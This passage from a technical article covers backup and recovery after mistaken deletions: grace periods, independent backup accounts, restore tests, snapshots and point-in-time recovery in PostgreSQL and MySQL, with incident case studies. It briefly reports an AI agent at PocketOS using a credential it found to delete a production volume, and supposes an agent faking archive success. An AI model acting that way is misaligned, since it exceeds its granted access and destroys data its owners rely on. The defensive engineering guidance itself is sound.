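Railway already had a soft delete in its dashboard. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data and emailed a link for restoring it. The same deletion through the programming interface (API) took effect immediately. People mostly used the dashboard, while scripts and agents used the API, so the deletions least likely to be reconsidered had no grace period.

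Another customer had found this out eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes claimed the same place in its file system. The customer deleted one of them through the API on 13 April, and it was the one with the production data. (The post doesn't mention an AI agent.)

The customer asked whether Railway had any copy, even a low-level one from its own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee didn't mention disaster backups. Railway may have had no usable copy of that volume, or its support staff may not have looked for one.

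After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour grace period and delayed the deletion of backups too. When sungkhum asked about this on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply apparently from a staff member confirmed the new rule. Abdelwahab adds that Railway will reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been ample. But 48 hours can be too short for a company that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, the window ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Google's usual grace periods of 15 to 60 days would cover that case.

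Crane also called for confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. A grace period works even if the owner approves the deletion by mistake, but the token used for the deletion must not be able to shorten it.

### UniSuper

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. On 2 May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the private cloud that the fund's systems ran on, including its failovers, according to The Stack's *Google praises UniSuper’s CIO after GCP error*. The case did not involve an AI agent.

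Google's staff had set up UniSuper's private cloud in early 2023 using an internal tool and left one field blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the system filled in a default term of one year. When the year ended, the system automatically deleted the cloud. Customers get a warning before a deletion they request, but nobody had requested this one, so UniSuper got no warning.

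In a joint statement with Google six days after the deletion, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two "geographies" and that the deletion reached both. Google later specified that the private cloud covered two zones (separate groups of data centers) within one region. Both zones belonged to one object in the control plane, so deleting that object emptied both.

Accounts of the surviving copies also differ. The joint statement credits backups held "with an additional service provider". Google says that backups in its own Cloud Storage, in the same region, were unharmed and helped with the recovery, as did third-party backup software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) concluded that without a third-party backup, the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google. This may be too strong, since Google's own storage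 still held backups.

If Google's explanation is complete, the backups survived because they belonged to a different service, which the one-year term did not cover, so they did not need to be stored far away. The same backups might not have survived the closure of UniSuper's whole account with Google, but a copy at another provider would have.

Even with good backups, recovery was slow because engineers had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, their network and their security settings before the data was usable. According to TechSpot, UniSuper came back online on 15 May, nearly two weeks after the deletion.

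The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, and took Railway's service offline. A customer can't restore from backups in a blocked account until the provider lifts the block, even though the block doesn't destroy them.

### A backup program that deleted research

In December 2021, the program meant to back up Kyoto University's research data deleted about 77 terabytes of it, with no AI agent involved. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the university's supercomputer, accepted full responsibility.

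The backup script included a cleanup step that deleted its own log files once they were more than ten days old. HPE's engineers revised the script, partly to make its variable names easier to read, and installed the new version while the old one was still running. Bash, which ran the script, reads a script piece by piece as it runs, so it started with the old version and continued with the new one, in which the renamed variables had no values yet. Without those values, the cleanup step searched the research storage instead of the log folder and deleted old files there.

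From 14 to 16 December, the script deleted about 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups. The university could not restore the files of four of those groups from backup. The script targeted old files, so it left those that researchers had changed in the previous ten days and deleted finished work, which people check less often.

A blank value widened the deletion here, as it did in Cloudflare's cleanup task. But the script could do this damage only because it had permission to delete the originals. Copying files requires only permission to read them and write elsewhere. If HPE had run the copying under an account with just those rights, the same bug would have produced error messages instead of deleting files. The university had until then backed up by mirroring, so it also said it would add incremental backups, which keep earlier changes for a time.

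### What makes a copy independent

PocketOS's agent found the token on the disk, though PocketOS had not provided it for the task. An engineer judging whether a backup is independent therefore has to consider every credential the agent could find, including those in old configuration files and its terminal's environment variables.

The usual answer is a second account with its own logins. The direction of the copying matters. If the production account sends its backups to the second account, it needs a credential that can write there, and an agent might find that credential. The shop can avoid this by letting the backup account fetch the copies:

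1. The production account backs up the orders database every night.
2. A program in the backup account reads the new backup, using a permission that allows reading only.
3. It saves the copy under a new name and leaves the older copies alone.
4. The shop keeps the backup account's logins off every machine on which the agent works.

An agent with full rights in production can then delete the night's backup before the program fetches it, or revoke the program's permission to read it. Either action would stop new copies from arriving but leave the existing copies intact.

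*Write-once storage* adds protection against the backup account's own users. Amazon S3's Object Lock attaches an end date to each stored version of a file. In "compliance" mode, no user, including the account's owner, can delete or overwrite that version before the date or move the date earlier. In "governance" mode, a user with a special permission can remove the lock, so an agent with an administrator's credentials might be able to do so.

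Closing the AWS account deletes locked files even in compliance mode, so a lock works best in an account that the agent's owner uses only for backups. Locks also make mistakes expensive. A one-terabyte backup every night with a 35-day lock takes up 35 terabytes. If somebody types 3,500 days instead, the company has to pay to store each backup for more than nine years, and it can't erase a customer's personal data from those copies before then.

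*Versioning*, which Grigorev turned on after his accident, is a weaker protection. When it is on, deleting a file by name only adds a *delete marker*, which hides the file while its versions stay in storage. Removing the marker brings the file back.

S3 can also copy files automatically to a second bucket (its term for a storage container), which may belong to another account. Most replication software would repeat the deletions there. S3 repeats only some of them:

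| Action in the first bucket | Effect there | Effect in the second bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file by name | A delete marker hides the file | None by default. If the owner has turned on replication of delete markers, the file is hidden here too |
| Delete one version by its identifier | That version is gone for good | None |
| Overwrite a file | The new version becomes the current one | The new version arrives, and the old one stays |

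Deletions in the first bucket never destroy versions in the second, so the second bucket acts partly as a replica and partly as a backup. Replication rules in S3's older format do copy delete markers, so a team with an old setup should check which format it has. The second bucket still receives every bad overwrite, and an application that reads only current versions will get the damaged files until somebody restores the earlier ones.

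An agent can also destroy old versions by adding a lifecycle rule that makes S3 delete them after a set number of days. Teams use these rules to save money, so the change could look like routine cleanup. S3 doesn't copy lifecycle rules to the second bucket, so an agent would need access to that bucket to do the same damage there. This is the main reason to put the second bucket in another account.

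### When the backup had already failed

The Swedish edition of the reality show *The Challenge* was due to start its second season on 22 November 2026. In October, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the finished episodes had been deleted. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server that held them, and that the agent had deleted the whole project beyond recovery. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that several hundred days of work had gone into the project.

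The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. It later denied the report, saying its investigation had concluded that human error was to blame and no AI was involved (Priestley, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, 2026). C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* (2026) reports the same denial.

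Neither side has published evidence that an outsider could check. Aftonbladet relies on unnamed sources, and TV4 has a commercial reason to protect its production. TV4 has at least named the person making its claim, programme director Mia Lindqvist, and says it investigated. The case shouldn't count as an agent's deletion unless better evidence appears.

*Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that there was no backup of the episodes to restore, and Lindqvist also attributed the problem to a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut every episode again, but the audience will have to wait until 2027 for the premiere, whoever deleted the episodes. Like the payment records at PocketOS, the footage isn't a backup of the lost work, but it lets people redo it.

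TV4 hasn't said when the backup failed or why nobody noticed. Backups can easily stay broken for a long time because nobody uses them day to day. A broken replica usually shows up as growing lag, but a backup job can write unreadable files every night without anyone noticing until they try to restore one.

A backup's success message means only that the program finished. If an agent emptied the orders table yesterday, last night's backup will have copied the empty table without errors.

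A *restore test* checks the backup by using it. Every week, the shop could load last night's copy onto a new server, count the orders, compare the total with the previous test, and check the date of the newest order. It should also time the restore. The test should use only the passwords and encryption keys that would survive the loss of the production account, since many companies keep the key to the backup in the system the backup is meant to replace.

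How often to test depends on how often backups break. Suppose a backup breaks at random moments, nobody notices until the next test, and the engineers then repair it at once. With λ breakdowns a year on average and *T* years between tests, the calculation is:

share of time without a working backup = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) ÷ (λ*T*)

When λ*T* is small, this is close to λ*T* ÷ 2, because on average a breakdown happens halfway between two tests. Reliability engineers use the same approximation for fire alarms and other equipment that stands idle until an emergency. For a backup that breaks once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), the formula gives:

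| Time between restore tests | Share of time without a working backup |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% |
| One month | 2% |
| Three months | 6% |
| One year | 21% |

If the shop also has a 10 percent chance each year of a mistaken deletion, yearly tests leave it with about a 2 percent yearly chance of having nothing to restore. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.2 percent. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the deletion and the broken backup are unrelated. The risk is higher if the same agent reorganizes the storage, breaks the backup job and later deletes the data.

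Google's reliability engineers recommend automating restore tests and running them continuously, because people tend to postpone manual tests. Grigorev's nightly restore is a small version of this. Automated tests also need a safeguard, because every run writes a whole database somewhere. Running them under a login with no access to the production database prevents them from repeating the University of Cambridge's mistake.

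## What can a snapshot bring back?

A restore test shows that a backup works, but how much data the backup returns depends mainly on when the system made it. A snapshot is the simplest kind of backup to reason about, because it preserves a disk exactly as it was at one moment. It is also quick to take, since many systems copy nothing at first.

### Copy-on-write with four blocks

These systems use *copy-on-write*. They leave the data where it is and save the old contents of a block only when a program is about to overwrite it. Suppose a disk has four blocks containing A, B, C and D, and an engineer takes a snapshot at 9:00.

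| Time | Event | Live disk | Saved for the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The engineer takes the snapshot | A B C D | Nothing |
| 10:00 | A program writes X to block 2 | A X C D | B |
| 11:00 | The program writes Y to block 2 | A Y C D | B |
| 12:00 | An agent overwrites all four blocks with zeros | 0 0 0 0 | A B C D |

At 10:00 the system copies B to a separate storage area before it lets the program write X. At 11:00 it saves nothing, because it already has the block's contents from 9:00. Anyone who opens the snapshot at 11:30 reads B from the storage area and A, C and D from the live disk. After the agent's mistake at noon, the storage area contains all four original blocks, so the engineer can copy them back.

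If the disk fails at 11:30, however, the snapshot is lost, because the storage area contains only B and the other three blocks were only on the failed disk. The storage area is often on the same disk anyway, as in the worked example in the Linux kernel documentation's *Device-mapper snapshot support*.

The same documentation warns that a snapshot becomes useless if its storage area fills up. Red Hat's *Snapshot of logical volumes* recommends an area of 3 to 5 percent of the disk if the data rarely changes. But a mistaken command can change a lot of data. If the orders table takes up half the disk, `DELETE FROM orders` rewrites all of its blocks, because PostgreSQL marks every row as deleted. An area of 5 percent would fill up a tenth of the way through the deletion, and the shop would lose the snapshot.

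Google Cloud offers copy-on-write instant snapshots, which start at zero bytes and grow as the disk changes. They stay in the same zone or region as the disk, and deleting the disk deletes them too. Google's standard snapshots are separate copies that remain after the disk is deleted.

Separate copies take up more space, but providers save some of it by copying only what has changed. In an example from AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work*, the first snapshot copies all 10 gigabytes on a disk, the second copies the 4 that have changed since, and the third copies 2 that have been added. The three snapshots take up 16 gigabytes, while three full copies would take up 32.

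### Snapshots of a running database

A database holds some recent changes in memory before writing them to disk. A *crash-consistent* snapshot contains only what was on the disk when it was taken, as if the power had been cut at that moment. When PostgreSQL starts from such a snapshot, it replays its change log, as it would after a crash. This is harmless as long as the snapshot includes the log.

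If a database's data and log are on different disks, the snapshots of both must be simultaneous. Otherwise the data might include changes made after the log ends, and the database might not be able to repair itself. Google Cloud can take snapshots of a group of disks at the same moment to prevent this.

For an *application-consistent* snapshot, the program first writes everything in memory to disk and briefly stops making changes. An AWS tool runs one script to pause writes before the snapshot and another to resume them afterwards. On Windows servers, AWS limits the pause to ten seconds. The method is most useful for programs that have no change log they can use to repair themselves.

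Application consistency doesn't help against a mistaken command. If the shop takes a crash-consistent snapshot while `DELETE FROM orders` is still running, the log has no commit record, so a database started from that snapshot treats the deletion as unfinished and shows all ten million orders. A snapshot of either kind taken after the deletion commits contains an empty table.

### How much work a restore loses

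Suppose an operator takes a snapshot every *S* hours and a mistake happens at a random moment. The newest snapshot is then equally likely to be any age from zero to *S*, which gives:

average loss of earlier work = *S* ÷ 2

worst loss of earlier work = *S*

If the operator rolls back the whole volume, the work done after the mistake disappears too. With *D* hours between the mistake and the rollback, the average loss is *S* ÷ 2 + *D* and the worst is *S* + *D*. The last two columns here assume that *D* is three hours:

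| Time between snapshots | Average loss of earlier work | Worst loss of earlier work | Average total with a full rollback | Worst total with a full rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 h | 24 h | 15 h | 27 h |
| 6 hours | 3 h | 6 h | 6 h | 9 h |
| 1 hour | 30 min | 1 h | 3 h 30 min | 4 h |
| 10 minutes | 5 min | 10 min | 3 h 5 min | 3 h 10 min |

Taking snapshots hourly instead of daily preserves a lot more work, but taking them every ten minutes preserves only another 25 minutes of work on average, because by then most of the loss comes from the delay before the rollback.

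Taking snapshots very frequently can reduce how far back an operator can go if the provider limits their number. Google Cloud lets users take an instant snapshot of a disk every 30 seconds but hold no more than 32 at a time. An operator who took them at that rate and kept the newest 32 could go back only about 16 minutes. If someone noticed the empty orders table after 20 minutes, every snapshot would contain the mistake.

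Teams can get around this by also keeping a few older snapshots. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers of the hosting service can combine daily snapshots kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. The loss then grows with the time it takes to notice the mistake. After ten days, the daily snapshots from before the mistake are gone, so the operator has to restore a weekly one and loses an average of three and a half days of work from before the mistake.

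### GitLab's six-hour-old snapshot

GitLab lost production data on 31 January 2017 after one of its engineers, with no AI agent involved, emptied the database folder on the wrong server. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives this sequence, with approximate times in UTC:

1. At 17:20 an engineer took a snapshot of the production database and loaded it into staging, to test ways of spreading the database's load. A scheduled job did this every day at 01:00, but the engineer wanted fresher data.
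2. From 19:00 the load on the production database rose. GitLab suspected spam, and later found that a background job was also deleting an employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse.
3. By 23:00 the only replica had fallen so far behind that the primary had already discarded the log records it needed. The engineers had to empty the replica and copy the whole database to it again.
4. The copying program seemed to hang. It was waiting for the primary, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made this clear.
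5. At 23:30 an engineer decided to empty the replica's data folder once more, in case leftover files were the problem, but ran the command on the primary.

The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command. By then only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained, as GitLab (2017) reported the next day. The replica couldn't take over because the engineers had already emptied it. They then went through the other recovery methods:

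| Method | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's file storage | The storage was empty. The export program was for version 9.2 of PostgreSQL and stopped with an error on GitLab's version 9.6 database |
| Snapshots by the hosting provider, Microsoft Azure | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers, because the other methods seemed sufficient |
| Daily snapshot for staging | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |
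| The engineer's manual snapshot | It worked, and was about six hours old |

The failed exports had triggered warning emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they weren't properly signed. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

GitLab restored the manual snapshot from its staging system. The system's cheap disks were slow, so the copying took around 18 hours, and the site was down for about as long. The staging procedure had removed customers' webhooks (automatic messages to other programs), so the engineers had to recover those separately.

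The restored database contained nothing written after 17:20. GitLab estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts, all from the six hours or so before the deletion. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

Without the manual snapshot, which existed only because of an unrelated test, GitLab would have lost nearly a day of data, the worst case for daily snapshots. GitLab then started taking snapshots every hour, which reduces the average loss from 12 hours to 30 minutes. It also now restores its database from backup every day and runs queries to check the result.

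### Restoring part of the data

GitLab had little choice but to restore its 17:20 snapshot, because almost nothing was left on the primary. If a mistake damages only some of the data, a full rollback also discards valid changes made since the snapshot. The operator can instead start a second database from the snapshot and copy the missing data into the live database while it keeps running.

The University of Cambridge used a version of this method after its engineers mistakenly restored an old backup to production in 2019, losing about 22 hours of data. The engineers found a newer backup about an hour later, but they assumed that users had already begun rebuilding their projects, so a second rollback would cause more disruption. They set up a separate copy of the site from the newer backup and let users transfer what they were missing, according to the university.

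Restoring from a snapshot is much harder when thousands of customers share the same databases. On 5 April 2022, a maintenance script at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. The sites belonged to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get them back (Atlassian, 2022). Atlassian's review of the incident doesn't mention an AI agent.

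The script was supposed to delete an old add-on from these sites. The team that requested the deletion supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the add-on's, and the deletion interface accepted either kind without a warning. An earlier run on 30 sites had worked because its list contained the right identifiers. Tests in staging couldn't reveal the error because the sites didn't exist there.

Atlassian had better backups than GitLab. It kept them for 30 days in a form nobody could alter, tested them regularly, and could restore any single data store to an earlier point in time. But each store contained many customers' data. Rolling one back would have undone the work of customers whose sites were still running, so the engineers had to extract the deleted sites' data piece by piece.

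At first they created a new site for each deleted one. Each new site had new identifiers, so they had to update the old ones in large amounts of stored data and coordinate with the makers of add-ons. The process took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and at that rate the whole recovery would have taken three weeks. On 9 April they proposed recreating the deleted records with their old identifiers. This removed more than half of the steps and took about 12 hours per site. They recovered 112 sites the first way and the other 771 the second.

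Most customers lost no more than five minutes of data. Atlassian initially restored some databases of 57 customers to an earlier point and had to recover the remaining data afterwards. Overall, it met its one-hour target for the recovery point but missed its target for the recovery time.

Atlassian's main remedy was soft deletion. If the script had only hidden the sites, their data would have stayed in the shared stores with the old identifiers, and the engineers could have made the sites visible again without using a backup. In a follow-up that November, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could delete data and was preparing to add a delay before deleting a site.

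### A dropped schema on Railway

A provider's soft delete covers only deletions that go through the provider. In 2026 a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked the company for help after losing a production database's tables to `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, which removes a named group of tables in one statement. In the post, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad says the database held the bookings, customer details and financial records of a business that teaches science to children, but doesn't say who or what ran the command.

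The customer had no backups but had read, in Abdelwahab's post about PocketOS, that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups of every database. In the reply marked as the solution, someone who may not work for Railway called the two cases "very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had asked Railway to delete a volume, and Railway has safeguards for that. In the customer's case, the volume was intact, and the database had carried out a valid command from its user. According to the reply, Railway couldn't undo that command without backups that the customer had set up.

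Railway's automated support gave a similar answer in August, after a database migration tool emptied another customer's database. The tool needs a scratch database that it can reset, and someone had given it the address of the production database. The support bot replied that Railway doesn't recover data lost to "user-initiated actions" (jguilhermesl, 2026, *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*).

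The disaster backups may well have contained both customers' tables, but Abdelwahab describes them as protection against hardware failures and disasters. The 48-hour grace period didn't apply because nobody had deleted a volume. An agent with a database password can therefore do lasting damage where the same agent with a control-plane token might not.

A scheduled volume backup would have restored the tables to their state at the last snapshot, but customers have to turn these backups on. (Cassandra, another database, automatically takes a snapshot before it drops a table.) The first customer had saved a copy of the database's files before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the data from the change log, but the thread ends without an outcome.

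Restoring the wrong snapshot can cause a further loss. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, restoring a volume backup removes all newer backups. An operator who restored Monday's snapshot and then realised that Wednesday's was also free of the mistake would be unable to restore Wednesday's. According to the more recent wording in *Backups*, however, the newer snapshots stay on the old volume, which Railway disconnects but keeps.

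Under either rule, it is safer to start with the newest snapshot that might be good and work backwards, because each restore risks only snapshots the operator has already rejected. The operator should also keep the old volume until someone has checked the restored data. It holds everything written since the snapshot, and an agent that deleted it because it looked unused would delete its snapshots too.

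## What does point-in-time recovery add?

GitLab lost about six hours of work because its newest usable snapshot was that old. If its engineers had kept a copy of the change log on another machine, they could have used point-in-time recovery to replay the log almost up to the deletion.

### Preparing a PostgreSQL server

The operator needs a *base backup*, which is a copy of all the server's database files, and an unbroken archive of the change log from then on. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to make both.

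PostgreSQL writes its log in segment files, normally 16 megabytes each, and reuses old segments once it no longer needs them for crash recovery. Archiving means copying each full segment elsewhere before PostgreSQL reuses it, with a command the administrator supplies. `pg_basebackup` makes the base backup while the server keeps running. The files change during the copying, so they don't quite match each other, but replaying the log corrects this. An export made with `pg_dump` can't serve as a base backup, because PostgreSQL can't replay the log on top of it.

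A newly installed server has no archive. The setting `archive_mode` is off by default, and changing it requires a restart, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL's settings. The archive command is also empty by default.

If the archive command fails, PostgreSQL keeps the segment and tries again. Segments then pile up, and if they fill the disk, the server shuts down. An agent asked to free disk space could stop the buildup by replacing the archive command with one that does nothing but report success. PostgreSQL would then discard segments that nobody had copied. Replay can't continue past a missing segment, so the shop couldn't restore to any moment between the gap and the next base backup.

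### Stopping before the deletion

Suppose the shop made a base backup at 02:00. An agent's `DELETE FROM orders` commits at 12:00 and somebody notices at 12:20. The operator can restore the data on a separate server:

1. Copy the base backup's files to the new server.
2. Fetch any log segments that the old server hasn't archived yet and put them in the new server's log folder.
3. Set `restore_command`, which fetches segments from the archive, set the target time to 11:59, and create a file called `recovery.signal`.
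4. Block ordinary users and start the server. It replays ten hours of log and, by default, pauses at the target.
5. Count the orders and look at the newest ones.
6. If they are right, run `pg_wal_replay_resume()`, which ends the recovery and opens the database for writing.
7. Switch the shop to the new server, or copy the orders back to the old one.

PostgreSQL compares the recovery target time with each transaction's commit time, so a deletion that started at 11:50 and committed at 12:00 has no effect on a database restored to 11:59. AWS's *Why is the point-in-time restore of my Amazon RDS DB instance* includes a sample log with a target of 12:54:30. Replay stopped at a transaction that committed at 12:56:14, and the last transaction it kept was from 12:51:14.

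An operator who knows the deletion's transaction number can use that as the target instead. But by default PostgreSQL replays the target transaction too, so the server would replay ten hours of log and then delete the orders again. Setting `recovery_target_inclusive` to off prevents this. According to the manual, times and named restore points are more practical targets because the right transaction number is hard to find. A *restore point* is a label that an administrator writes into the log with `pg_create_restore_point()`. A delivery pipeline could write one before every migration or agent session, so nobody would have to work out the exact time afterwards.

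A recovery target that is slightly too early is better than one that is slightly too late. If the server pauses too early, the operator can shut it down, set a later target and continue from there. If it has already replayed the deletion, the operator has to copy the base backup again and start over.

After a recovery, PostgreSQL gives the log a new *timeline* number, which keeps new segments from overwriting the old ones. The operator can therefore still restore a second copy from the original history, for example to see the orders that customers placed between 12:00 and 12:20. A recovery restores every database on the server and cannot restore just one table, which is another reason to recover on a separate machine.

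### Skipping the mistake in MySQL

MySQL 9.7 enables the binary log by default, but MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Binary Log* notes that the server normally stores it in the data directory. An agent that deletes that directory destroys the log along with the data. The shop also needs a full backup to start the replay from.

MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Event Positions* gives an example of recovering from a dropped table. The full backup ends at position 155 in the log, and the DROP TABLE statement lies between positions 232 and 355. The operator restores the backup and replays the log from 155 to 232, which returns the database to the moment before the drop. The operator can then replay the log from 355 onwards, which skips the drop and keeps the later work. The manual advises selecting the range by position, because selecting by time is more likely to miss events.

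PostgreSQL can't skip the mistake during replay because its log records changes to blocks on the disk, and later entries only apply correctly if the blocks are as the deletion left them. Skipping can fail in MySQL too if later changes depended on the mistake. For example, if someone responded to the loss by recreating the table, that statement fails in the replay because the table is still there.

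In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested the documented methods on four database systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, and found that they undid every loss of protected rows from scripted mistakes.

### What the archive misses

PostgreSQL archives only completed log segments, so the contents of an unfinished segment exist only on the server. If the shop writes one megabyte of log a minute, a segment takes 16 minutes to fill. On a quiet night, at 20 kilobytes a minute, it takes more than 13 hours.

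After a mistaken DELETE this doesn't matter, because the server is still running and the operator can fetch the unfinished segment from its disk. But an agent that deletes the server's volume through the control plane destroys that segment as well, and the shop loses everything since the last one it archived. (A replica on another volume would still have these changes, because deleting a volume doesn't go through the change log.)

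The setting `archive_timeout`, also off by default, limits this loss by making PostgreSQL start a new segment at regular intervals. A minute or so is reasonable, according to the manual. Each segment takes up 16 megabytes however little it contains, so a one-minute interval can produce 1,440 segments, or 23 gigabytes, a day before compression. Amazon RDS uploads its logs every five minutes, according to AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS*.

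None of this helps if the same login or account can delete the archive too.

### How long a restore takes

The recovery time is roughly:

recovery time = size of the copy ÷ transfer rate + hours of log ÷ replay speed

Replay speed here means how many hours of log the server can replay in one hour. Suppose the base backup is 600 gigabytes, the network transfers 100 megabytes a second, and the server replays four hours of log per hour. Copying takes 1 hour and 40 minutes, and the rest depends on the age of the base backup:

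| Time between base backups | Average recovery time | Longest recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 22 h 40 min | 43 h 40 min |
| 1 day | 4 h 40 min | 7 h 40 min |
| 6 hours | 2 h 25 min | 3 h 10 min |

The rates are illustrative, and an operator should measure both in a restore test. With weekly backups, replay takes nearly all the time, so a faster network would hardly help. PostgreSQL can also make incremental backups, which contain only the blocks changed since an earlier backup. These make frequent backups more practical, but they require log summaries, which PostgreSQL doesn't keep by default.

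A restored managed database can appear ready before all its data has loaded. Amazon RDS loads the data from storage in the background, and a query has to wait if it needs a block that hasn't loaded yet. AWS suggests reading important tables in full to load them sooner.

The formula also assumes that the first attempt succeeds. At Resend, which sends email for other companies' software, it didn't. On 21 February 2024 somebody at the company ran a database migration on a local machine, but the command pointed to production and dropped every table. No AI agent was involved. Kinoshita (2024), in *Incident report for February 21st, 2024*, gives these times in UTC:

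| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:56 | The migration starts, and staff notice the dropped tables a minute later |
| 05:01 | They begin a restore |
| 11:02 | The restore finishes, but the data isn't back |
| 11:33 | They find that they had chosen the wrong backup timestamp |
| 11:48 | They double the database server's memory and processor cores |
| 12:05 | They begin again from an older backup |
| 17:01 | The second restore finishes |
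| 17:05 | The service is fully available again |

Resend noticed the mistake almost immediately but lost seven hours because of the wrong timestamp. The switch to an older backup suggests that the first one already contained some of the damage, although Kinoshita doesn't say so. Doubling the hardware shortened the restore only from six hours to about five. If a provider can restore to a new server, a team that is unsure which timestamp to use could start two restores at once, each to a different time.

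Resend lost the data written between 04:50:00 and 04:56:27, a gap it describes as five minutes, and was still working to fill that gap when the report came out. It had no later changes to merge because it accepted no requests during the outage, but customers couldn't send email through the service for 12 hours.

### The work done after the mistake

Most services keep accepting changes until somebody notices the problem. Suppose the shop's customers placed 300 orders between 12:00 and 12:20. Switching to a server restored to 11:59 brings back ten million orders but loses those 300, along with every new customer and changed address from those 20 minutes. As with a snapshot, it is usually better to copy only the ten million missing orders from the restored server into the live database.

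This works well when the mistake only removed rows. If it changed rows instead, say by raising every price by 10 percent, the operator has to compare three versions of each row: before the mistake, just after it, and now. A row that hasn't changed since the mistake can safely go back to its old value. If an employee has edited the price in the meantime, somebody has to decide which value is right.

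A *foreign key* is a rule that a row must refer to an existing row in another table. For example, each order must belong to a customer. If a customer closed their account at 12:10, the database will reject that customer's old orders when they are copied back. An order must also be copied back before its items, because they refer to it.

A *sequence* is the counter that generates order numbers. In a restored database, it returns to roughly its 11:59 value. If the shop switches to that database, a new customer may get the same number as someone who ordered at 12:05 and already has a confirmation email. The operator should move the counter past the highest number already issued before reopening the shop. Copying orders back into the live database avoids this problem after a DELETE, which doesn't change the counter. But TRUNCATE in MySQL resets it, so orders placed since then have the same numbers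 as old ones.

Restoring a database doesn't undo what its programs have done elsewhere. The bank has still charged the 300 customers, and the warehouse may have sent out their parcels. The shop can also repeat actions. If an email was waiting at 11:59 and went out at 12:01, the restored database lists it as unsent, and the mailing program will send it again. Card payments can be duplicated in the same way, which is worse. The operator should turn off these programs before opening the restored database, then compare its contents with the records of the bank and the email service.

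### How Linear replayed five hours of changes

Linear did this kind of merge for thousands of customers after a migration emptied several production tables on 24 January 2024. Lallo (2024) reports in *Post mortem on Linear incident from Jan 24th, 2024* that the migration finished at 07:20 UTC. Users kept seeing the deleted data for a while because Linear caches copies on their devices and in front of the database. An engineer noticed strange notifications at 07:52. The company closed the service at 09:56 and reopened it at 10:48 with a backup from 04:47.

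Linear had point-in-time recovery and could have restored its data to 07:01, just before the migration. The engineers didn't consider it because they had never tested it and had no tools for doing it quickly. Instead, they restored a full backup, which they had often practised. This got the service running again within an hour, but it added more than two hours of work from before the migration to what they had to merge afterwards.

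Linear's engineers could merge the lost changes back in because Linear's software keeps its own log of changes to synchronize users' devices. Each entry records who made the change, the type of change, and the item's resulting state. Before restoring the database, the engineers made a new backup to preserve this log. They then wrote a script to reapply the lost changes one workspace (a customer's shared area) at a time. The script first did a dry run for each workspace, and engineers investigated any errors.

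Some changes couldn't go back in:

- If somebody had already written a new description for an issue or document, the script left it in place.
- The engineers had no way to connect users created during the five hours to a login, so they skipped those users and everything that involved them.
- The script skipped changes to items that no longer existed.
- Linear didn't restore new workspaces or connections to other companies' software, and asked customers to set them up again.

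The restore also disrupted the service that sends changes to users' devices. The service had stored the number of the last change it sent, but the restore moved the numbering backwards. Clearing the stored numbers and restarting the service fixed this.

The outage lasted about an hour, but the merge took until 08:39 on 26 January. It affected 19 percent of workspaces, including 7 percent that were missing only automated changes. Linear could not recover 4,136 changes. It closed its service two and a half hours after the mistake and spent two days merging, while Resend was offline for 12 hours but had only a few minutes of data to re-enter. Closing a service to new changes as soon as somebody finds a mistake makes the merge smaller. A read-only mode, which Linear planned to build, lets people keep looking up their data.

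### Managed services and instant branches

Companies that rent their databases from a provider usually don't have to run the archive themselves. Amazon RDS restores to a new database server and leaves the original unchanged. Google's Cloud SQL does too, according to Google Skills, the company's training site. Railway restores to a new service next to the original.

Neon and Databricks offer *branching*, which is much faster. Their storage keeps a continuous history of changes, and a branch is a database that starts from any moment in that history. Creating a branch copies no data, so the first part of the recovery-time formula is close to zero. In an example from Databricks, someone drops a table at 10:23, and the operator recovers it by creating a branch from 10:22 and extracting the table.

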